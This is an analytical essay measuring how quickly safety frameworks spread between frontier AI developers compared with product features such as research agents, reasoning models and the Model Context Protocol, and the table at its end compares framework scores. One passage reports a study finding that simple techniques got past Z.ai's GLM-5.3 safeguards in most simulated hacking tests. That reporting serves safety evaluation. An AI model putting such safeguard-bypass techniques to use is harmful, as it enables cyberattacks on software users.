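# How safety practices spread between competing AI developers, compared with product features

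## What counts as spreading, and how to measure it

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems sell similar products to many of the same customers, and ideas pass between them. Some of these ideas are product features, such as a new chatbot function. Others are safety practices, which companies use to find out whether their systems could cause serious harm and to prevent that harm. Social scientists call the spread of new ideas between organisations diffusion. How well safety practices spread matters for AI safety because most of them began as voluntary measures. If one company invents a better test for dangerous behaviour, the test does not reduce the risks from its rivals' systems until the rivals adopt it.

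For product features, one example is Deep Research, which Google gave to paying users of its chatbot, Gemini, on 11 December 2024. According to Citron's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (2024), the user types in a question, Gemini drafts a research plan for the user to revise or approve, and after a few minutes of browsing the web it produces a report with links to its sources. OpenAI added a function with the same name and much the same purpose to ChatGPT 53 days later, on 2 February (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced its own version on 15 April in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025).

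The safety example began in September 2023, when Anthropic published a policy tying tests for dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months", according to Anthropic (2026). In both examples, two rivals followed one developer within months. That is weak evidence that the examples are alike, because it doesn't show how much the rivals adopted, how many other companies joined them, or whether any company later backed out.

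### The companies and the practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. There is no official list of them, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a workable one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had seven experts grade nine companies for the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places. The others were Meta and xAI from the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from China, and Mistral from France. The institute chose companies based on a public leaderboard of models, continued investment in frontier systems, and region, so the boundary is not strict. DeepSeek stayed on the list even though it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

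A product feature is something a customer can see and use, such as a research function, a voice mode or a connection to other software. Rivals can try it the day it appears.

A safety framework, or scaling policy, is a developer's published policy that ties tests for dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), these policies typically consist of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Safeguards are protective measures of this sort, and a common one is a classifier, a separate program that screens what users type and what the model answers.

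A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A framework instead sets out what the developer will do with its models in general. Some developers say "model card", which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives as the older term. Strictly, a model card covers only the model and a system card also covers the software around it, but in practice companies mix the two.

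Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully, often by searching for inputs that get past its safeguards. The method is older than the AI industry and began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, such as why it gave a harmful answer that a red team found.

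### Four measures

First-follower lag is the time between one developer introducing a feature or practice and the first rival doing the same. For Deep Research, it is 53 days. The lag is easy to calculate, but it covers only the first two developers.

Coverage is the share of a named group of developers that has adopted the feature or practice by a given date. It can vary greatly with the choice of group. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with a published safety framework. Twenty companies had by then signed a pledge to publish one, most of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, so coverage among signatories was 60 per cent. Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have a published framework, including all of the top three.

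Depth of adoption is how much of the original practice a follower takes on, in writing and in conduct. The written part can be measured by counting. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for the model's files and conditions for halting development. Six frameworks contain all nine, and the one from the Canadian developer Cohere contains four. Counting elements is crude, though, because a vague clause counts the same as a strict one. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all contained the nine elements in December 2025, but about half a year later reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave them grades ranging from B- to C-.

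Persistence is whether an adopter keeps the practice at the same strength over later releases and revisions. It needs its own measure because safety policies change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. A count of companies with a framework would have included Anthropic throughout, whatever the revisions added or removed.

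An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. An industry has five developers: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm. On 10 January 2030 Alder introduces a release check with five parts. Before each release it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, test its hacking ability, let outsiders repeat the tests, publish the results, and hold the model back if safeguards are not ready. On 9 February Birch announces its own release check with only the two tests, and in October 2031 it drops the hacking test. Cedar starts testing for hacking in July 2031. Dogwood and Elm adopt none of the five parts.

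| Developer | Introduces the check | Parts at introduction | Parts on 10 January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 January 2030 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Birch | 9 February 2030 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Cedar | 10 July 2031 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Dogwood | not yet | none | none |
| Elm | not yet | none | none |

The first-follower lag is short, at 30 days, but few rivals followed and they adopted little. Coverage is 40 per cent after a year and 60 per cent after two. These figures include Alder itself, so only one of its four rivals had adopted any of the check after the first year. Depth at introduction is 40 per cent for Birch and 20 per cent for Cedar, and Birch's persistence is poor, since it has dropped half of what it adopted. Together, the four rivals now carry out two of a possible twenty parts of the check (five each).

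Now suppose Alder also launches a voice mode, the first rival takes 90 days to match it, and all four rivals sell a full version within the year. The safety check spread three times as fast as the voice mode if we measure only first-follower lag.

### What makes measurement hard

The first difficulty is that a feature can be announced before most people can use it. Google previewed Deep Research in August 2024, months before the launch, and at first offered it only in English. 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced rolls out ‘Deep Research’ as first agentic feature* (2024) reports that Google extended it to over 45 languages and more than 150 countries nine days after the launch. OpenAI started with Pro subscribers, added all Plus subscribers on 25 February and reached free users on 24 April. Jackson's *Get 'Balance of Speed and Quality' From Claude AI Model’s Research Responses* (2025) reports that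 Anthropic's version began as an early beta for three paid plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil.

OpenAI's lag is therefore 53 days from launch to launch. It is 76 days if the count ends when Plus subscribers get the function, 134 days if it ends when free users do, and more than five months if it starts with Google's preview. All of these measures are defensible, but comparing the shortest figure for a feature with the longest one for a safety practice would not be. Launch and publication dates are the easiest to find for both features and safety practices, so they are the natural default, as long as nobody reads them as dates of general use.

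With safety practices the gap can be much wider. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for stricter safeguards once a model exceeded certain capability levels, and Anthropic first activated them in May 2025, about twenty months later. Anthropic was not necessarily late, since the stricter rules were conditional from the start. But until then, outsiders could read the commitment but couldn't see how it worked in practice. System cards can also come out after the products they cover. The day after OpenAI launched deep research, it said that it had run safety tests on the underlying model and would continue testing, and it promised to publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers.

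Order in time is also weak evidence of copying, because two firms may arrive at the same thing independently. OpenAI built its research function on a version of a forthcoming model, which it had trained on browsing tasks, and it is unlikely that all of this work began after 11 December. OpenAI could, however, have taken the idea from Google's August preview. Similar safety frameworks may also have a common source. METR writes that it introduced the concept in 2023, before any company had published a framework, so companies with similar documents may have drawn on the same adviser. The essay *Two Anthropics* suggests that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be alike because large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure developed them in parallel. A first-follower lag can establish that a rival came second, but showing that the first firm influenced it takes other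 evidence, such as a statement by the people who made the decision or a detail too odd for two firms to have come up with separately.

An average adoption lag makes the industry look faster than it is if it leaves out firms that have not yet adopted. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul pledge that had published no framework by late 2025, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In the invented example, Birch took one month and Cedar eighteen, an average of nine and a half. Dogwood and Elm have gone 24 months without adopting, so the average for all four rivals is at least 16.75 months, and that minimum rises with each month they wait. Statisticians call such cases censored observations, because only the minimum wait is known. The simplest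 remedy is to report what share of all firms, including non-adopters, had adopted the practice by fixed dates.

The hardest problem is that much of what matters happens inside the companies. Customers soon notice when a product feature fails, but they have no comparable way to tell that a red team had two days for a job that needed two months. The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its 2026 survey. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because standardised external audits are lacking.

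A company may neglect a safety practice it has published, or follow one for years without publishing anything about it. So the evidence of how fully companies adopt practices in writing is fairly good, but the evidence of how fully they follow them is poor, and a high score for written adoption can't substitute for evidence of conduct.

### The "race to the top"

Anthropic says safety practices should spread through a "race to the top", where one developer's higher safety standards put competitive pressure on others to raise theirs. The name reverses the more familiar "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut safety precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

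Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "ignite a race to the top on safety" as one of seven company values. The company says it wants to keep setting the industry's bar for safety and security, and to create a situation where developers must compete to build the safest systems. It adds that the market agrees that trustworthy systems are important. Customers played a smaller part in Anthropic's 2026 explanation of the thinking behind its scaling policy. The company had hoped that announcing the policy would encourage other developers to introduce similar ones, and that these would in time become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.

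In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company was the first to release a responsible scaling policy and that the other companies all followed within a few months. He also said that the influence runs both ways: "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them."

If the theory is right, a short first-follower lag should be followed by rising coverage and depth across the industry. The leader's move should be the cause of that rise, and the rise should occur in firms that no regulator was pushing in the same direction.

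## How fast product features are copied

Product features provide a comparison for judging how quickly safety practices spread, since the same companies copy features from each other. The table shows how many days after the originator's launch competitors copied each of five features. "About" means the lag is based on a week or month rather than an exact date.

| Feature | Originator | First rival | Later rivals |
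|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | OpenAI, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek, 20 November 2024 (69 days) | Google, 19 December 2024 (98); xAI, February 2025 (about 160); Anthropic, 24 February 2025 (165) |
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic, November 2024 | OpenAI, March 2025 (about 120) | Google, April 2025 (about 135) |
| Research agents | Google, 11 December 2024 | OpenAI, 2 February 2025 (53) | Anthropic, 15 April 2025 (125) |
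| Open weights for a leading reasoning model | DeepSeek, 20 January 2025 | Baidu and others in China, during 2025 | OpenAI, 5 August 2025, with a weaker model (197); Anthropic, not yet |
| Autonomous cyber exploits | Anthropic, April 2026 | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 (at most 22) | Z.ai, by September 2026 (about 150) |

A reasoning model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced the first such model, o1, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of its own model online 69 days later and reported that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. Google followed with a model that the programmer Simon Willison, in *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”* (2024), described as the company's first in the "o1-style" class. Albergotti wrote in *Google unveils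 its first Gemini 2.0 ‘reasoning’ AI model* (2024) that it used techniques o1 had pioneered.

xAI's Grok 3 arrived in mid-February 2025 with a thinking mode, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the research group Epoch AI lists as a reasoning model, followed on 24 February. At least five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index therefore had a reasoning model within 165 days. Seitz (2025), in *The AI Arms Race*, quotes an industry analyst, Alexander Harrowell, who expected as much. Once a major new feature like this appears, Harrowell said, "it will be replicated everywhere else".

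Google still describes itself as the pioneer of research agents. OpenAI added a visual browser to its version in July 2025, and since February 2026 it has let users follow the agent's work in real time, interrupt it and limit searches to sites they trust. The feature has also spread beyond the nine companies in the index. The product menu on Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists a research agent, also called Deep Research, and a coding product.

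The 2026 row concerns a capability more than a feature. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and limited access to trusted defenders. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, at most 22 days later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both models' jumps in hacking ability among the largest it has observed. That gap is far too short to copy such a model, so OpenAI almost certainly developed the capability independently.

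Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a more troubling case. It showed a strong ability to build exploits about five months after Mythos Preview, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so the comparison of safeguards deserves some caution. GLM-5.3's capability is less in doubt, because a US government testing centre also ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

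### A feature that spread only partway

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Customers value open weights as a product feature, but the feature has spread unevenly. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes Meta's Llama-2-70B of 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its full reasoning model, which *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* presented as a rival to o1 that people could use or modify for free.

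Several Chinese developers then did the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as one reason, which is direct evidence that DeepSeek influenced the decision.

OpenAI followed R1 with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, 197 days later, on 5 August 2025. It kept the more capable GPT-5, released two days after that, closed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months after GPT-5. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model in the more than 680 days since R1.

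Even early adopters of open releases have wavered. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay arguing for open models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's own service. Meta reportedly still plans to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Alibaba has also shown signs of turning towards closed releases. So companies can copy a commercial feature superficially or later abandon it, just as they can with a safety practice.

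### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of technical rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar, a code repository or a company's files. Before MCP, developers generally had to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and a hundred tools would need up to 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 110 implementations. A tool's owner sets up a small program called an MCP server, which any application that supports the protocol can use.

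Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Hugging Face's *MCP is at a Tipping Point* (2025) describes how OpenAI adopted it in stages. In March 2025 OpenAI added MCP to its software kit for building agents. At the end of May it let developers connect its models to MCP servers over the internet, and in early June it let people build their own connectors to private systems. Google announced its support in April, and at the end of May said that Gemini's programming interface and software kit would support the protocol. Microsoft added MCP to several developer tools, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called MCP "key to enabling the agentic web". OpenAI's deep research gained the ability to connect to any MCP server only in February 2026, about fifteen months after the protocol's release.

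In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund together, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. OpenAI and Block each contributed a project of their own. MCP's maintainers kept their role, so the donation changed the protocol's ownership more than its day-to-day management.

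By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits. Hugging Face had reported 3.7 million downloads in one week in June, a rate of roughly 16 million a month. The two counts may not cover the same packages, but downloads clearly grew a lot.

OpenAI and Google most likely adopted a competitor's standard, MCP, instead of writing their own because a connector is worth more when it works everywhere. If OpenAI had launched a competing protocol, it would have had to persuade thousands of tool owners to do the same work twice. By adopting MCP, it could offer its customers the servers that already existed. It gave up little by doing so, because Anthropic had published the rules for anyone to use and the protocol did not make Claude a better model than OpenAI's. Hugging Face similarly describes the decision as a strategic investment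 in shared infrastructure, though it was not a neutral observer, since it had just launched an MCP server itself.

OpenAI and Google adopted MCP eight or nine months before the foundation existed, so neutral ownership can't explain their initial decision. It may help explain why they keep using MCP, since a company that has built its products around a protocol has good reason to worry about a rival changing it. Anthropic stressed that the transfer would keep MCP neutral.

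Rivals also had to follow MCP more closely than most features they copy. OpenAI could imitate Google's research agent loosely and still have a good product, but an application that breaks any of a protocol's essential rules fails to connect, and its developers find out at once.

### How long a capability lead lasts

Launch dates don't show how good a rival's version was. For open-weight models, researchers can estimate this by taking a model's test score and counting back to the day a closed model first reached the same level.

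The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka applied this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December 2026, he put the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day for each day without a better open-weight model. Earlier models had similar lags at release, 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 95 days for Kimi K3.

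Epoch AI gets comparable results from its own index. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. These averages are weak evidence that the gap is widening, because they cover different periods and models. After Kimi K3 was announced in July 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had narrowed from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

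On hacking tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trail by about seven months. The choice of tests matters more than these differences. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on private ones. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

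Developers can also choose which test results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 results Moonshot AI released with the model. But Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.6 Sol higher.

The two kinds of measurement give very different lags for DeepSeek. Its first reasoning model appeared 69 days after o1-preview, but Raschka gives a lag of 130 days for R1, its first reasoning model with open weights. Some of the difference comes from Raschka's method, which counts a model only once its developer publishes the weights. But a preview that does well on two mathematics tests is also a smaller achievement than a model that matches its rival across a broad index, even though a feature table records both as reasoning models.

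None of these figures measures the gaps between the leading closed developers, which are often too small to establish. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, from 16 April 2026, scores 156.2 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released 56 days earlier, scores 156.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so Anthropic may not have been behind. The gap between countries is clearer. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. All such estimates use public releases, and as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

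### How rivals copy

The easiest way to learn how to copy a feature is to use it. Anyone with a subscription to a research agent can see which questions it asks before it starts, what kinds of sources it cites and how it lays out its reports. A competitor can imitate that design without knowing anything about the training behind it.

Even an announcement helps rivals copy a feature, because it shows them that the feature is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others put serious effort into repeating it. OpenAI's announcement of o1 also named the general method, reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. Several companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation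 used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. An older example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

Competitors have less to guess when a developer publishes papers or open-source releases. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described the training in detail, and the licence let others train new models on R1's outputs. This copying goes in both directions, since companies with far more computing power can study the same papers and open models.

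Knowledge also spreads when researchers gossip or change employers. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral, but doubts that staff moves favour the smaller companies overall. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so researchers also move to the leading companies. No one has published a good measure of how much know-how spreads through gossip and job moves.

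The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a very large number of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Google has long complained about this, and according to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its methods. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, were enough to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

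Distillation can transfer a narrow skill well. DeepSeek's R1 scores 97.3 per cent on a standard set of mathematics problems, and a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scores 83.9. On difficult science questions, the small model scores only 33.8 per cent, against R1's 71.5. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power needed to approach a frontier model several-fold, but not tenfold. Followers would still need to do much of the trial-and-error training themselves. A developer can prevent others from distilling its best model by keeping it from the public, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview.

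Even a company that knew at once how to reproduce a rival's model would need time to train its own, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example. DeepSeek's lag was only 69 days, which suggests it was already working on reasoning when o1-preview appeared. But training time doesn't explain every lag in the table. Supporting MCP required no new model, yet OpenAI took more than twice as long to adopt it as to launch its own deep research tool. OpenAI probably spent much of that time waiting to see whether the protocol would catch on.

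## How safety frameworks spread

The text of a safety framework is easier to copy than a reasoning model, because any rival can read the original for free and write its own without a training run. Carrying out a framework is harder than writing it, because the developer has to run the tests, tighten its security and perhaps hold back a product that customers want. A rival can therefore adopt a similar document quickly and put off carrying out most of it.

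### From threshold to safeguard

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In a common threat model for biological weapons, a chatbot gives someone with some scientific training but no expertise in pathogens enough help to make a weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes a serious danger. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons.

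Next, the developer tests whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on an open-source biology benchmark.

A weak test can miss a real ability, so OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test versions of a model that it had deliberately trained for the misuse in question. A developer that tests too rarely may also discover a dangerous ability long after the model has acquired it. To avoid this, Google DeepMind planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give warning before a model reached a threshold, according to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

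Once a model crosses the threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft, and deployment measures, such as classifiers or limits on access, make the model harder to misuse. Many frameworks also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

The earliest frameworks arranged these steps differently. Anthropic (2023) sorted whole models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. It judged Claude to be at level 2 at the time. It promised not to release a level 3 model if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It had not yet written the rules for level 4 but promised to do so before its models reached level 3.

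OpenAI scored four kinds of risk separately, from low to critical, once without safeguards and once with them. If a model scored "high" for biological weapons without safeguards, for example, OpenAI would have to tighten the security around it. OpenAI could release the model if safeguards brought the score down to "medium". If the score stayed at "high", OpenAI could continue to develop the model but not release it, and if the score was "critical" even with safeguards, development would have to stop. Google DeepMind set thresholds in four areas of risk but left itself more discretion in deciding how to respond, because it would take into account the overall balance of benefits and risks.

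### Who has a framework

The table shows how many developers had published a framework by each date, both among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index and among the twenty that signed the Seoul pledge.

| Date | New frameworks | Time since Anthropic's | Index companies | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | – | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | 90 days | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
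| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 241 days | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| By the end of 2024 | Magic | up to 15 months | 3 of 9 (33%) | at least 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | 503 days | at least 4 of 9 (44%) | at least 5 of 20 (25%) |
| By the end of March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | up to 18 months | 5 of 9 (56%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| December 2025 | none | about 27 months | 5 of 9 (56%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

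Both groups are based on today's membership, which makes early coverage look a little worse than it was. Some of these companies had no model near the frontier in 2023, and no company had signed the pledge before May 2024.

Much of the increase in frameworks seems to have come around a single deadline. The 2024 edition of METR's comparison covered three frameworks and mentioned one from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, in a footnote. By March 2025, METR listed twelve. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories had promised to publish their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. Meta (2025) published its framework about a week before that summit. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* predicted several more within days, as companies tried to appear to be meeting the pledge. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, released an update the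 day after Meta, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

After that, adoption stalled. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had still not published a framework, and the institute was urging Mistral to publish a full one. METR's list of signatories without a framework in late 2025 also included 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. Moonshot AI, which makes the best open-weight model, is neither on that list nor among the twelve adopters.

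Several of these companies publish the weights of powerful models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking ability and weak safeguards. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. However, a company may have a framework that outsiders can't see. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give their frameworks to an EU office, which is not the same as publishing them.

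Existing adopters have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Meta's second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control over AI systems to the original two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after one of its models, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Some revisions have weakened earlier commitments, so late adopters may have weaker versions to copy.

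### Slower than a product feature?

OpenAI was the first to follow Anthropic, publishing its framework 90 days later. That is within the range for three product features, where the first rivals took 53 days to launch a research agent, 69 to preview a reasoning model and about 120 to support the Model Context Protocol. OpenAI (2023) had announced 37 days after Anthropic's policy came out that it was developing a framework, but publication is the fairer date to compare with a product launch.

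Frameworks spread more slowly than features among the later followers. The second rival took 241 days to publish a framework, about twice as long as the second rival took for any of those three features (98 to 135 days). Meta, the next of the nine index companies with an exact date, took 503 days. Five of the nine companies had reasoning models within 165 days, while frameworks took at least three times as long to reach five companies. More than a year later, the number of companies with frameworks was still five.

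The four rivals in the index that published a framework took about 11 months on average. By 3 June 2026, the other four had each gone 988 days without publishing one. Including those waits raises the average for all eight to a minimum of nearly 22 months.

Safety frameworks spread more slowly than reasoning models, but one practice and a few features can't establish a general rule. The comparison also uses famous features, which people remember partly because rivals copied them. Open weights spread less readily, as OpenAI took 197 days to match them and Anthropic still hasn't.

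Meta published just before the deadline in its pledge, so its 17 months are also poor evidence of how long a company needs to write a framework. Without the pledge, it might have taken longer or never published. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before any signatory's deadline, so their frameworks are more plausible examples of the imitation Anthropic hoped for when it wrote in 2023 of a "race to the top".

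Publication dates may also make the frameworks seem to have spread faster than they did. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 but aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025, at least 15 months after Anthropic published its policy. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August, about 23 months after Anthropic's.

### What the followers copied

OpenAI's 2023 framework credits other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and encourages the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. The link on those words leads to a post by ARC Evals, as METR was then called, rather than to Anthropic's policy. Anthropic itself had thanked ARC Evals for originating the approach. Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind was following the "emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling". That was the British government's term, as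 Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* mentions in welcoming the government's support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say that they joined an existing movement, but neither statement names Anthropic. ARC Evals, as a shared adviser, and the British government probably helped to spread the idea.

The South Korean company Naver seems to have copied more directly from Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind planned to retest its models whenever the computing power used in training rose sixfold, or after three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Two companies are unlikely to have chosen the numbers three and six independently. Naver also seems to have copied them without the reason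 for them, because computing power is easy to measure, while a sixfold rise in "performance" could mean many things.

The definitions of danger are similar too. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave a high risk score to a model that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a biological threat. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, later set its threshold at helping someone with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft's framework refers to a person with a science or engineering education, and Magic's to a "non-expert". Biological or chemical weapons appear in all twelve frameworks except Cohere's, which concentrates on everyday harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

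Of the nine common elements in METR's comparison, deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updates have spread furthest, appearing in all twelve frameworks. Eleven frameworks cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting a deployment and a schedule for tests each appear in nine. Only eight frameworks give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capabilities during tests.

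The elements that would restrict a company most if a model turned out to be dangerous are thus among the less common ones. A promise to halt development could delay the next product, and thorough testing makes it more likely that the company will have to keep that promise, whereas promising to update a policy commits it to little. Amazon's framework has every element except conditions for halting development. xAI's lacks those conditions, a testing schedule and a commitment to full testing.

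Even so, average adoption looks deep by this crude count. The eleven developers that followed Anthropic included 80 of a possible 99 elements, or 81 per cent.

### What the followers left out

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same twelve frameworks more strictly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, which has rated AI companies' risk management since 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, based on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds possible harms. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how it decides how much risk is acceptable and measures it. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

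Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, for 780 scores in all. A criterion that the company never mentioned scored zero, partial coverage with few details scored 25, and thorough coverage with minor gaps scored 75. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones. One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

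The table sets their results beside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Developer | Framework published | Elements (of 9) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | by March 2025 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | 21% |
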